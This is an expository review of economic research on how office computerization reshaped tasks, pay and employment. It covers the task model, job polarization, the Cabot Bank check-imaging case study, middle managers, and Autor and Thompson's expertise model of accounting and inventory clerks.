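In 1976 the Department of Labor's career handbook described secretaries as relieving their employers of routine duties so they could do more important work. By 2000, it described secretaries as training staff, doing research on the internet and taking on "new responsibilities once reserved for managerial and professional staff".

Autor and colleagues looked for changes in the tasks within occupations by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Examiners had revised their ratings for occupations covering 73 percent of employment, and the economists assumed no change in the rest. Occupations that adopted computers faster lost more routine cognitive tasks and gained more interactive and analytic ones.

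The averages give less support to the prediction that computers would relieve workers of drudgery. Within occupations, routine cognitive tasks fell by 2.8 percentiles per decade, but interactive tasks rose by only 0.6 and analytic tasks fell by 0.4. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a job can become less routine without becoming more skilled. On this evidence, people who stayed in the same occupation had less routine work but not much more skilled work.

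Job advertisements give a more continuous picture. In *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) processed about 7.8 million ads from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and studied changes from 1950 to 2000. They counted words that stand for each type of task, such as "bookkeeping" and "calculating" for routine cognitive tasks, "designing" for analytic tasks and "negotiating" for interactive tasks. They also used software to add words that appear in similar contexts. In a 1960 ad for a transportation advertising supervisor, the method found three interactive words ("advertising", "media" and "sales") and one analytic word ("creating").

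The table gives the number of such words per 1,000 words of advertising, with the occupations weighted to match American employment.

| Type of task | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.92 | 4.22 | 5.48 |
| Non-routine interactive | 5.03 | 4.99 | 4.46 | 5.54 | 6.53 | 7.14 |
| Routine cognitive | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

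Across all types of task, including manual ones, 88 percent of the change over the 50 years occurred within job titles. The rest came from some titles becoming more common and others less common. Atalay and colleagues found a similar result when they used broader occupational categories, a shorter list of words, or only one newspaper.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that computers took over routine tasks. About nine-tenths of the decline in words for routine cognitive tasks in job ads came before 1970, and there was no further decline after 1980, when personal computers spread. Punched-card machines and central data processing could explain some of the early decline. So could changes in how employers wrote ads, since they may not bother to list tasks that every applicant expects. By contrast, almost all of the growth in words for analytic and interactive tasks came after 1970.

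Atalay and colleagues also repeated the earlier calculation of movement between occupations, using their word counts from 1977 in place of the Dictionary ratings. They too found that employment moved toward analytic and interactive occupations. But they found that it also moved toward occupations with more routine cognitive tasks, by 7.5 percentiles between 1960 and 2000, whereas the Dictionary ratings show a fall of 5.6 percentiles by 1998. Both sources show that routine office work declined, but they differ on when and where.

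*New technologies and the labor market* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2018) examined which technologies the ads mentioned. Between 1960 and 2000, most new information technologies were associated with more analytic tasks and fewer routine ones, as the task model predicts. They were also associated with fewer interactive tasks, which the model does not predict. Microsoft Office, which matters here because so many office workers used it, was an exception to the increase in analytic tasks.

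Ignoring changes within occupations can hide most of the effect of changing tasks on earnings inequality. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) examined the ratio between the earnings of men near the top and near the bottom of the pay scale, which grew by about 52 percent between 1960 and 2000. Changes in tasks accounted for more than half of this growth when the analysis allowed the content of occupations to vary over time, but for about a tenth when it did not. Routine manual tasks contributed most and routine cognitive tasks only a little, so this result has more to do with factories than offices.

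Germany has better data because its government institutes asked workers directly. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a talk on her research, Spitz-Oener (2008) described four surveys between 1979 and 1999, each covering 23,000 to 28,000 people. The surveys recorded which activities people performed at work and used the same occupational titles throughout. For each type of activity, she calculated the share of the listed activities that each person performed. Someone who did two out of four analytic activities would score 50 percent.

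In *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands* (2006), Spitz-Oener used the West German data and found that occupations required more complex skills in the late 1990s than in 1979, with the greatest change where computers spread fastest. Changes within occupations accounted for about 36 percent of the rise in workers' education. According to Atalay and colleagues, her results imply that almost all the change in West German tasks happened within occupations. Each survey questioned different people, so even these data can't show whether a particular typist moved on to better tasks or someone better educated replaced her. But they do show that the change was not peculiar to American job ratings or newspaper ads.

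### Job polarization

Kantenga (2018) defines job polarization as growth in high-paid and low-paid jobs relative to those in the middle. The task model helps explain it because much of the work in the middle consisted of routine tasks. Bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production took some training and paid accordingly, but they followed procedures that programmers could write down.

Non-routine tasks are more common at the two ends of the pay scale. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) explains that law, medicine, management and engineering demand judgement and usually a long education. Cooking a meal, cleaning a hotel room and driving a truck through city traffic need little formal training, because most adults can already see, move and adapt to their surroundings. Even so, these tasks were extremely hard to program. If computers remove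 routine jobs, a larger share of the remaining jobs must be at the top or bottom of the pay scale.

Explaining polarization requires a third kind of task, non-routine manual work, which computers neither replace nor improve much. The equation leaves this work out because its non-routine labor covers only analytic and interactive tasks. A bookkeeper who loses her job may be unable to become an accountant but able to work in a restaurant. Competition from people like her could hold down restaurant pay, so growth in low-paid jobs need not raise wages.

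American data support this account better for managers and professionals, whose share of jobs grew, than for non-routine manual work. Non-routine manual tasks had been declining since 1960. Autor and Price found that the decline stopped around 2000 and that the score for these tasks then rose slightly, from 42.5 to 43.1 by 2009.

Women's jobs changed most. Between 1980 and 2009, American women's routine cognitive score fell by 20 percentiles, compared with 7 for men, while their interactive score rose by 19. Their work moved up the skill scale on average, but that doesn't rule out polarization. Spitz-Oener expected polarization in West Germany to be stronger among women, because their routine tasks had declined sharply while their non-routine manual tasks had grown. The pay gap between German men and women shrank by about 9 percentage points between 1979 and 1999, and she estimated that changes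 in tasks explained about half of this.

Offshoring could also reduce the share of middle-wage jobs, because the explicit rules that let a firm program a task also let it send the task to cheaper workers abroad. Kantenga lists both globalization and technology as possible causes of job polarization. Economists disagree more sharply about whether polarization explains growing pay inequality. Goldin and Katz (2012) thought globalization, weaker labor market institutions and changing social norms had each played some part, and researchers at the Economic Policy Institute argue that the task model fails to account for the main changes in wages.

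### The slowdown after 2000

Autor and Price extended the original series to 2009. The score for routine cognitive tasks kept falling, from 42.6 in 2000 to 39.5 in 2009. But the scores for analytic and interactive tasks stopped growing after decades of increases. The analytic score was 64.2 in 2000, 63.3 in 2006 and 63.9 in 2009. The interactive score was 66.4, 66.1 and 66.7 in the same years. The pause began before the 2008 financial crisis, so the recession can't have caused it.

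In the model, cheaper computing should keep raising the demand for non-routine work, so the flattening after 2000 is a problem. Autor and Price called it a puzzle. Their measurements may partly explain it, since they held the content of each occupation fixed and would miss a shift to analytic work among people who kept their job titles. The levels are also uncertain. After Autor and Price adjusted the data for new occupational codes, the rise in analytic tasks between 1960 and 1990 was 10.8 percentiles, compared with 6.2 in the original paper. This uncertainty casts less doubt on the flattening after 2000, because two different measures of non-routine work both stopped rising.

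In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Beaudry, Green and Sand argued that demand for cognitive tasks, the kind that usually go with higher education, stopped rising and began to fall in about 2000. In their model, cognitive work builds up a lasting stock that, like a computer system, takes more people to build than to maintain. Firms need many skilled workers while they are adopting a new technology, and fewer once the stock is in place. Demand for skilled work can therefore fall even while the technology is still in use and improving.

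Beaudry and colleagues found that highly skilled workers moved down the occupational ladder into jobs that less educated people had traditionally done. This pushed some less educated workers further down the ladder and others out of work. If they are right, the growth in skilled work during the 1980s and 1990s was partly a temporary effect of installing computers.

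## How managers rebuilt jobs from the tasks that were left

The task model predicts which tasks a computer will take over, but not who will do the rest. A firm that automates four of a job's six tasks still has two to assign. It can give each to a different person, or give both to one person along with the tasks left over from three other jobs. The skill and pay of the resulting jobs depend partly on that choice.

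The most detailed evidence comes from *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), a study of how two departments, on separate floors of one building, processed checks at a large American bank before and after it began to photograph them. The bank is called Cabot Bank in the study, a pseudonym for one of the country's 20 largest banks, according to The American Prospect (2003). Autor and colleagues noted that Cabot put the same technology into both departments and that one group of managers oversaw them. One department ended up with narrower jobs and the other with broader ones.

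Starting in 1998, the economists held 25 interviews over 15 months, observed each department for about ten hours, and obtained management's records of wages and productivity. Six of the interviewees had worked there for more than 20 years and could describe the old jobs.

### Cabot Bank before check imaging

The central job downstairs, in deposit processing, was proof machine operator. An operator might receive several hundred checks from a K-Mart store, with a deposit slip and an adding-machine tape. She removed the staples, turned the checks to face the same way, keyed in each amount and compared the total with the slip. If they differed, she looked for the cause, which could be her typing error, a mistake at the store or a lost check.

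About 3 percent of checks went upstairs to exceptions processing because the account was overdrawn or closed, the customer had stopped payment, or the amount was large enough to require a signature check. The jobs there were already narrow, and one manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door". Of the 650 clerks, about 65 percent handled overdrafts, 15 percent handled stop-payment orders, 15 percent verified signatures, and the remaining 30 or so carried boxes of checks between groups. Most of the clerks were women with high school diplomas, and 30 percent left each year.

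This arrangement served customers badly. A customer short of cash might write several checks and then stop payment on them. One large check could go to three clerks, each of whom had to find the same piece of paper and saw only part of the problem. The bank might wrongly charge the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee, and nobody upstairs could explain the whole case.

After Cabot adopted check imaging in 1994, clerks no longer had to pass paper checks around. A high-speed camera photographed both sides of each check, and authorized employees on either floor could view the image at the same time. Software also tried to read the amounts, and by 1999 it succeeded with about 57 percent of the checks.

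### Downstairs: one job became three

The managers of deposit processing followed a template from the equipment vendor. The computer recorded legible amounts, and the bank divided the operator's other tasks among three jobs. Check preparers removed staples, keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read, and image balancers found the errors in deposits that did not add up.

| Job | Hourly pay, in 1998 dollars | Workers per million checks |
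|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | $10.03 | 67 |
| Check preparer, 1998 | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer, 1998 | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Image balancer, 1998 | $11.00 | 22 |

53 people did the work of 67. Cabot laid nobody off, because it was buying other banks and its volume rose from 1 million checks a day to 2.8 million. The department grew to 148 workers, about 40 fewer than it would have needed at the old rate.

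Check preparers earned 5 percent less than the operators had, and image balancers earned 10 percent more. The bank recruited operators to become balancers and gave them 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. Most made the change successfully.

The published figures for keyers' pay are slightly inconsistent. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour with bonuses, and both the journal article and a magazine version, the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), give this as $2.00 more than balancers earned. Balancers earned $11.00, so the difference is $2.50. Average pay across the three jobs must have been between $10.27, if no keyer earned a bonus, and $11.26, if they all earned the top rate. That is 2 to 12 percent more than operators earned ten years earlier.

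Keyers' job prospects were worse than their pay. The bank needed fewer of them per million checks as the software improved, and they no longer had to work in the same building as the checks. Another bank, SunTrust, had already begun sending check images from many sites to an efficient group of keyers near Atlanta.

### Upstairs: several jobs became one

The vice president in charge of exceptions processing wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". When his managers asked the clerks what irritated them, they said the bank should divide the work by customer account instead of by type of exception. One clerk would then handle everything that went wrong with an account, and could see when a stop-payment order was about to cause a mistaken overdraft charge. Clerks needed 80 hours of training to learn to handle every type of exception.

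The managers designed this arrangement for check imaging but introduced it before the imaging system was ready. By the end of 1995, 530 clerks still working with paper were handling the 65,000 daily exceptions that had previously taken 650 clerks. The size of the improvement surprised the managers. Imaging then ended the searches through boxes, and a year later the same workload took 470 clerks. The bank again avoided layoffs because so many clerks left each year anyway. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost positions.

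Autor and colleagues credited reorganization with about two-thirds of the productivity gain because it accounted for 120 of the 180 positions eliminated. Its share was closer to three-fifths when measured by exceptions per clerk, which rose from 100 a day to 123 after reorganization and 138 after imaging. Reorganization mattered more than the cameras on either measure, but it might not have happened without them. Cabot's managers said banks without imaging still kept the narrow jobs. They said they hadn't reorganized in the late 1980s because the bank had been busy absorbing its acquisitions.

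The reported 27 percent rise in pay, from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, overstates the increase because the two figures cover different groups. The lower figure is the average for the 80 percent of workers in jobs that did not require them to work independently, show initiative or supervise others. The higher figure is the average for the whole department. If the other 20 percent had earned $14 an hour, for example, the department's starting average would have been $11.31 and the rise 19 percent. The magazine version treats both figures as pay for lower-level staff and dates the first to 1988, while the text of the journal article dates it to 1993.

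The bank also changed whom it hired. Managers found it hard to teach people to "see the whole picture", so they began asking applicants how they had solved problems in earlier jobs or at school. The new process favored college graduates, whom the department had not recruited before. Some of the increase in average pay therefore probably went to new hires rather than the clerks who had done the old jobs.

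Higher pay offset about half or more of what the bank would otherwise have saved on wages. The number of clerks needed for the same workload fell by 28 percent, but their hourly pay bill fell by only 8 percent at the reported rates, or 14 percent under the $14 assumption.

### Why the two floors differed

Autor and colleagues argue that managers combine tasks when doing one helps with another. For example, knowing about a stop-payment order helps a clerk judge an overdraft. Removing staples doesn't help with balancing a deposit, and the researchers suspected that proof machine operators had done both only because passing paper between workers was expensive. Once the bank could send images between workers at almost no cost, it could divide the job and let people specialize.

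Regulation also limited how much the downstairs managers could redesign the work, because the law required banks to return paper checks to the banks that had issued them. Upstairs, managers cared more about customer service and wanted to make the jobs more interesting. They didn't have to broaden the jobs, since some banks adopted imaging and kept their exceptions clerks specialized. The economists suspected that broader jobs would be more efficient in the long run, but they had only a few years of evidence from a single bank, an early adopter.

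### The argument about deskilling

Long before check imaging, researchers disagreed about whether new technology made work less skilled. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers separate planning work from doing it. They split skilled jobs into simpler tasks, partly to control the work and partly to pay skilled wages only for the tasks that need skill. He expected this to happen in offices as it had in factories. Cabot's deposit department fits the wage argument. After check imaging, removing staples moved from an operator paid $10.03 an hour to someone paid $9.51.

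Shoshana Zuboff, in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), described a more hopeful possibility. A computer that carries out a task also produces information about it, and workers who can see that information can use more judgement. She called this "informating", in contrast to automating. It depended on managers being willing to share information and authority.

Braverman's account only partly fits the downstairs floor, and Zuboff's only partly fits the upstairs floor. Downstairs, Braverman's account describes what happened to the job better than what happened to the operators. The bank split up the job, and computers tracked each keyer's speed, much as supervisors had once counted key-punch operators' boxes of cards. However, the largest of the new jobs paid more than the old one, and most operators moved into it.

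Cabot had deskilled the upstairs jobs while it was still using paper, by dividing exceptions work into single tasks. The prospect of imaging led it to put the tasks back together, which let one person see all of a customer's problems. This change is closer to Zuboff's account, but better computer information can't explain the first and larger gain, because the clerks achieved it with paper checks.

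The clerks who stayed upstairs had less drudgery, as predicted. They spent less time searching through boxes and more on problems that needed judgement, and their pay rose. It is less clear what happened to the clerks who left, because the economists did not follow them. The department then had fewer openings for high school graduates. Both floors needed fewer of these workers for a given number of checks, even though their managers had designed opposite kinds of jobs.

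### Why productivity gains came late

Reorganization also helps explain why computers seemed for years to do so little for the economy, a puzzle economists called the productivity paradox. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox* traces the puzzle to a 1987 account by Steven Roach, who found that spending on information technology had grown dramatically in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity stayed flat. The economist Robert Solow remarked the same year that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

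Data on individual firms soon led to a different conclusion. *Is Information Systems Spending Productive* used records from 367 firms and estimated that computers earned a gross return of more than 50 percent a year. The study concluded that the paradox, if it ever existed, disappeared between 1987 and 1991. A gross return does not subtract depreciation, but 50 percent is still suspiciously high for a machine that any competitor could buy. One possible reason is that the firms also had costs that the data did not record, such as retraining and redesigning work.

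The timing of the gains supports this explanation. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared growth in computers with growth in output at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers appeared to earn an ordinary return when growth was measured over a single year, but their contribution was up to five times greater when it was measured over five to seven years. The two results should be similar if computers delivered their whole benefit on installation, so the difference suggests that firms needed years to make the other changes that made computers valuable.

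Some of the difference may come from errors in the records, which tend to obscure small changes over one year more than large changes over seven. Successful firms may also have bought more computers because they were growing. Slow reorganization could still have mattered, but these possibilities make the fivefold difference an uncertain measure of how much.

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) provides more direct evidence. It found that American firms tended to combine investment in information technology with reorganization of work and new products and services. Each change was more productive in combination with the others, and firms that adopted them employed more skilled workers. Computers had a greater effect on the demand for skilled labor in firms that had also reorganized. These findings make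 Cabot's upstairs floor look less like an exception, though firms with skilled staff may simply find it easier to reorganize.

Cabot can't confirm that the changes reinforced each other. That would require four staffing figures for the same workload:

- With neither change, the department needed 650 clerks.
- With reorganization alone, it needed 530.
- With both, it needed 470.
- With imaging alone, the number is unknown.

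Imaging eliminated 60 positions after the reorganization. If it would have eliminated fewer under the old narrow jobs, then imaging and the reorganization each made the other more valuable. Autor and colleagues were almost certain that imaging alone would have raised productivity, but they had no estimate of how much.

The bank's managers had been occupied with other things, which seems to be why they delayed the reorganization. The case for change may have become compelling only once imaging was on the way. The cost of training seems too small to explain the delay, even allowing for higher pay and some disruption. Training 530 clerks for 80 hours each takes 42,400 hours, or about 21 years of one person's full-time work, while the reorganization saved the work of 120 people every year.

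Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, added that many benefits of computers are intangible and therefore hard to measure. At Cabot, the count of exceptions per clerk did not include the benefit to a customer who no longer paid two mistaken fees. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found that the link between computers and productivity in firms appeared well before national productivity growth picked up.

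### Middle managers and control of the computers

Computers affected managers' jobs as well as clerks' jobs. Many writers expected middle managers to disappear, because much of their work was passing information between executives and the people who ran daily operations. In 1988 the management writer Peter Drucker forecast that more than 60 percent of them would be gone within a decade.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed 16 studies and found that they contradicted each other. Interviews in 19 insurance companies indicated that computers had reduced the number of management levels. At a shoe manufacturer, computerization cut clerical staff by 17 percent but increased managerial staff by more than 22 percent. In 53 state employment agencies, automation freed lower-level managers from routine tasks, and their superiors then delegated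 more decisions to them. The studies that found growth were somewhat better, but few of the 16 clearly defined a middle manager.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer proposed that the effect of computers on middle managers depended on who controlled computing and who made the organization's other decisions. Executives who controlled computing would use it to replace middle managers. Middle managers who controlled it would automate the routine parts of their own work and expand their departments, since their pay and status depended on how many people they managed. Where executives made most other decisions, middle managers' work was more routine and therefore easier to automate.

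| Expected change in the number of middle managers | Executives control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Executives make most other decisions | Large decrease | Small increase |
| Middle managers make many other decisions | Small decrease | Large increase |

They applied the idea to a natural gas distributor they called Energy Inc., where executives controlled both. Between 1988 and 1991, the company cut its middle managers from 173 to 155, while its total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. In one case, a new system gave the head of operations direct access to manufacturing data that the appliance section's middle managers had handled. Two years later, the company laid those managers off.

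Most of the software was running before the government deregulated the industry in 1986, but the company did not use it to cut managers until competition reduced its profits. So the software made the cuts possible, and financial pressure led executives to make them. The case tests only one of the table's four combinations, and a company under that much pressure might have cut managers even without the software.

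*Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), a follow-up survey of 155 city governments, found that computing was associated with fewer middle managers where authority was centralized and more where it was not. This fits the theory, although a survey can't establish which came first. It may also help explain why the number of American managers grew so much despite forecasts like Drucker's, although the national figures don't count middle managers separately.

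### Office support jobs after 2007

The best evidence on whether other employers broadened office support jobs comes from after the main period of computerization. In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, Dillender and Forsythe (2022) analyzed more than eight million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. The most common software in the ads was ordinary office software such as Word and Excel. Most offices had by then used personal computers for well over a decade, so the results concern the spread of further software rather than the first arrival of computers.

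When a firm began asking for new software in its ads for a particular job title, it also asked for more skill and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. The pattern resembles the upstairs floor at Cabot more than the downstairs one.

Dillender and Forsythe compared local labor markets. Firms in a booming city might buy software and hire graduates for unrelated reasons, so the researchers predicted each area's software use from its historical mix of jobs and from national trends. In areas where software use in office support jobs was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, employment in those jobs was about one percentage point lower. The share of office support workers with a degree was 2.5 percentage points higher, and those graduates earned over 3 percent more. Pay for office support workers without degrees showed no clear change.

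Job advertisements show what employers ask for, which may differ from what people do once hired. Some employers may also have raised their requirements because the recession that began at the end of 2007 gave them more applicants to choose from, though a national recession would not by itself explain why requirements rose more in jobs where employers adopted new software.

Outside office support, the same difference in software use reduced pay by about 1 percent for college graduates and 4 percent for other workers. Total employment rose, but women with college degrees got all of the additional jobs, and women without degrees had the largest pay losses.

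## Whether the remaining work needed more expertise or less

In 1980 the United States had 1.62 million accounting clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, and 0.54 million stock and inventory clerks. Both groups spent much of their time on routine tasks, many of which computers took over during the next four decades. The two groups' pay and employment moved in opposite directions, although the earlier task model suggests that they should have fared about the same. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explained the difference by looking at the tasks that computers did not take over.

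| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Recording transactions, filing, basic arithmetic and bookkeeping | Tracking stock, compiling inventories, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Complex reconciliation, solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Employment, 1980 → 2018 | 1.62 → 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 → 1.48 million (+175%) |
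| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 → 2018 | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |

Inventory clerks started out earning more than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less. Autor and Thompson's (2026) lecture slides, titled *Expertise* like the paper, show pay rising by about 22 percent and employment by about 63 percent across most other American occupations. By comparison, accounting clerks did better on pay and much worse on jobs, while inventory clerks did the reverse.

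### How the model works

Autor and Thompson use "expertise" to mean a worker's ability to perform specific tasks. Expertise earns workers higher pay, and it also excludes people from jobs that require tasks they can't do.

Their model makes two assumptions that the earlier task model did not. The first is that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one. An air traffic controller could work as a crossing guard, but few crossing guards could direct aircraft. The second is that workers must do every task in their occupation that a machine does not. Every occupation in the model includes some generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, that any worker can do but machines cannot.

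The model ranks people and tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. Automation starts at the bottom of the scale and climbs. A person with expertise e can work in an occupation whose hardest task has difficulty φ if

φ ≤ max(e, I)

where I is the level that automation has reached. In other words, either the worker or a machine must be able to do the hardest task.

Suppose the hardest task is at 0.4 for inventory clerks and 0.7 for accounting clerks, and automation climbs from 0.2 to 0.4.

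1. At the start, 60 percent of people can work as inventory clerks and 30 percent as accounting clerks.
2. Machines take over the inventory clerk's hardest task. Everyone can do what remains, so people from worse-paid jobs move in, and inventory clerks' pay drops to the level of other work that needs no expertise.
3. Machines also take over more of the accounting clerk's easier tasks. She has more time for the hard ones and gets more done, while 70 percent of people still can't compete with her, so her pay rises.

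The model is less convincing about why there are fewer accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson say that removing easy tasks raises the expertise required, so fewer people qualify. But the accounting clerk in their example always had to do the hardest task, and 30 percent of people qualify both before and after the change. In the equations, the number of workers in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that more people can now enter. To make the required expertise rise, Autor and Thompson replace the difficulty of the hardest task with the average difficulty of all the tasks, as they acknowledge in a footnote. That could be realistic if some clerks used to post entries all day and pass the problems to a colleague, since software would leave them with little to do. But the model requires each worker to do every task in the occupation, and those clerks did not.

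The pay of the two kinds of clerk in 1980 also fits poorly with the formal version. In the model, more expert occupations pay at least as much as less expert ones, so the better-paid inventory clerks should have kept their barrier for longer. Autor and Thompson note that the general structure allows machines to take over tasks in any order, and their example depends on that flexibility.

Managers can also divide a job's tasks among several workers, as Cabot Bank did when it split the proof machine operator's job into three. Autor and Thompson do not model why tasks stay together, but they suggest that separating them often costs too much. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for instance, because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that occupational licensing also affects how much expertise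 a job requires. A license requirement could keep newcomers out even after software had taken over the difficult part of the work.

### Scoring tasks by their vocabulary

To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson used the words in each task's official description to measure how much expertise the task required. Specialists coin words for things they deal with often and other people rarely do. Economists, for example, can say "elasticity" to each other but would need a whole sentence to convey the idea to a stranger. So if officials needed specialized words to describe a task, the task probably takes specialized knowledge.

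Autor and Thompson count a word as expert if it is rare and confined to a few subjects. "Pernicious" is rare, but writers use it in law, medicine and literature, so it doesn't indicate any particular training. They took word frequencies from a guide for educators based on 60,000 samples of text. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so "luminance", which is about 1,000 times rarer than "color", scores about 30 points higher. Some everyday words, such as "mop", are rare enough in print to look expert, so they adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

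The descriptions came from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O\*NET, the government database that succeeded it. The two sources almost never describe the same task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used word embeddings, which turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how close a match had to be.

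They illustrate the method with file clerks. In 1977 a file clerk might "operate keypunch to enter data on tabulating cards", and by 2018 file clerks entered data into a computer. The method counts this as one task lost and another gained, though one could reasonably call it the same task on a new machine. Some of the measured change in tasks is therefore probably a change of equipment.

In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) gave two more office examples, using an earlier version of the score. Statistical clerks stopped compiling names and addresses and filing charts, but still applied mathematical formulas to technical problems and checked processed data for errors, so their work became more expert. Typists' work became less expert by the same measure, because they stopped transcribing recorded messages through earphones and continued to type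 letters and sort mail.

### Which tasks, and how many

Autor and Thompson combined these scores with census data on pay and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018. Losing tasks can leave people in an occupation with less to do and change the average difficulty of the remaining work. Autor and Thompson estimated these two effects together, comparing occupations within 12 broad groups such as managers, production workers and administrative support.

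| Change in an occupation over a decade | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, number of tasks unchanged | about +1.8% | about −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent, expertise unchanged | about +3.3% | about +14% |

A standard deviation here measures how much occupations differed in expertise in 1980. When an occupation has more tasks, both pay and employment rise, as they would if demand for workers increased. When it needs more expertise, pay rises but employment falls, as would happen in a shortage of qualified workers. The two kinds of change were almost unrelated across occupations, which makes it easier to separate their effects.

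The pattern in pay held whether the expertise an occupation required changed because it lost tasks or because it gained them. The evidence on employment comes mostly from lost tasks, because the estimates for added tasks were in the expected direction but too imprecise to show much.

These relationships are statistically clear, but they explain little of what happened to any particular occupation. By themselves, changes in expertise account for 3 to 4 percent of the variation in pay growth and about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. Pay for accounting clerks, for example, grew about 14 percent more than pay for most other occupations. At the estimated rate, their expertise score would have had to rise by about three-quarters of a standard deviation to explain that, but the average rise across administrative support was about an eighth of a standard deviation. Expertise may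 have mattered more than this calculation implies, because a crude score tends to make the true relationship look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Administrative support contains most of the jobs that office computers affected. Its expertise score rose more than that of any other broad group, yet its pay rose by about 4 percent a decade, compared with 6 percent for all workers. Part of that gap arose because people moved into better-paid occupations, which raised the average for all workers.

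### Routine tasks as the easy part or the hard part

Tasks can change for reasons unrelated to computers, so Autor and Thompson ran a separate test on routine tasks. They had the language model GPT-4.1 classify each task description as routine, abstract or manual, then reviewed 100 of its answers and agreed with 89. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018.

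For each occupation, they calculated how the average expertise of its 1977 tasks would change if all the routine tasks were removed. The calculation uses only the 1977 task descriptions, so later changes in pay could not have influenced it. Relative pay rose in occupations where the routine tasks had been the easy part of the job, and fell where they had been the hard part. A predicted gain of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with pay growth about 5 percent higher over the whole period from 1980 to 2018.

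This may explain why earlier studies found no consistent fall in pay in routine occupations, even though employment in them fell. If computers raised pay in some of these jobs and lowered it in others, the average would hide both effects.

Autor and Thompson also report that occupations split almost evenly between those that routine automation should make more expert and those it should make less expert. The even split means little because they first subtracted each broad group's average, which tends to put about half the occupations on each side. Over the whole period, average expertise rose in 10 of the 12 groups.

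The test's results for employment are weaker. Across the full sample, predicted changes in expertise had no detectable relationship with employment. A strong relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. These jobs did not fit the model, which assumes that machines always leave some generic work for people.

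The test omits typists, bank tellers and mail carriers. All of their recorded 1977 tasks were routine, so no tasks would have been left to score. This is a serious gap for understanding office automation, because the model may describe occupations that computers changed better than those they nearly eliminated.

### Other explanations

The number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because demand for bookkeeping was saturated. A firm needs correct accounts but may have little use for twice as much bookkeeping, so if software doubles what each clerk can do, the firm may need fewer clerks, however many people are qualified. The model rules this out by assuming that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy so much more of its output that total spending on it rises. Autor and Thompson concede that saturation is a plausible alternative.

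A fall in demand would normally reduce pay, but accounting clerks' pay rose. This can happen if firms let their least skilled clerks go first, which raises the average pay of those who remain. In their 2024 lecture, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's pay from the education, age, sex and race of its workers. These predictions captured about three-quarters of the relationship between expertise and pay. This suggests that when an occupation became more expert, its pay rose largely because it employed different people, and much less because employers paid similar people more. In the 2025 paper, with the newer score, they found signs of both effects but could not reliably separate them.

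For inventory clerks, the obvious rival explanation is the growth of warehousing. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give Amazon as an example of a company whose systems took over the expert parts of inventory work. Amazon also became the second-largest private employer in the United States. Online shopping would have created many warehouse jobs even if the work had not become easier.

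Growth in demand would normally raise pay, but inventory clerks' pay fell. A lower barrier to entry explains the combination of more jobs and lower pay better than a warehouse boom does, although the boom probably explains much of the increase in jobs. Other changes, such as weaker unions or a move to cheaper regions, could also have held pay down, and two occupations are too few to rule them out.

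Vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill, and some of its scores are implausible. In the lecture slides by Autor and Thompson, operating punched-card sorters and collators scores far higher than monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft. Names of obsolete machines are rare words, so an office that discarded its old equipment can seem to have lost expertise. Executives' work scores too low because officials describe it in vague, common words such as "prepare plans". Among managers, higher expertise scores went with slightly lower pay.

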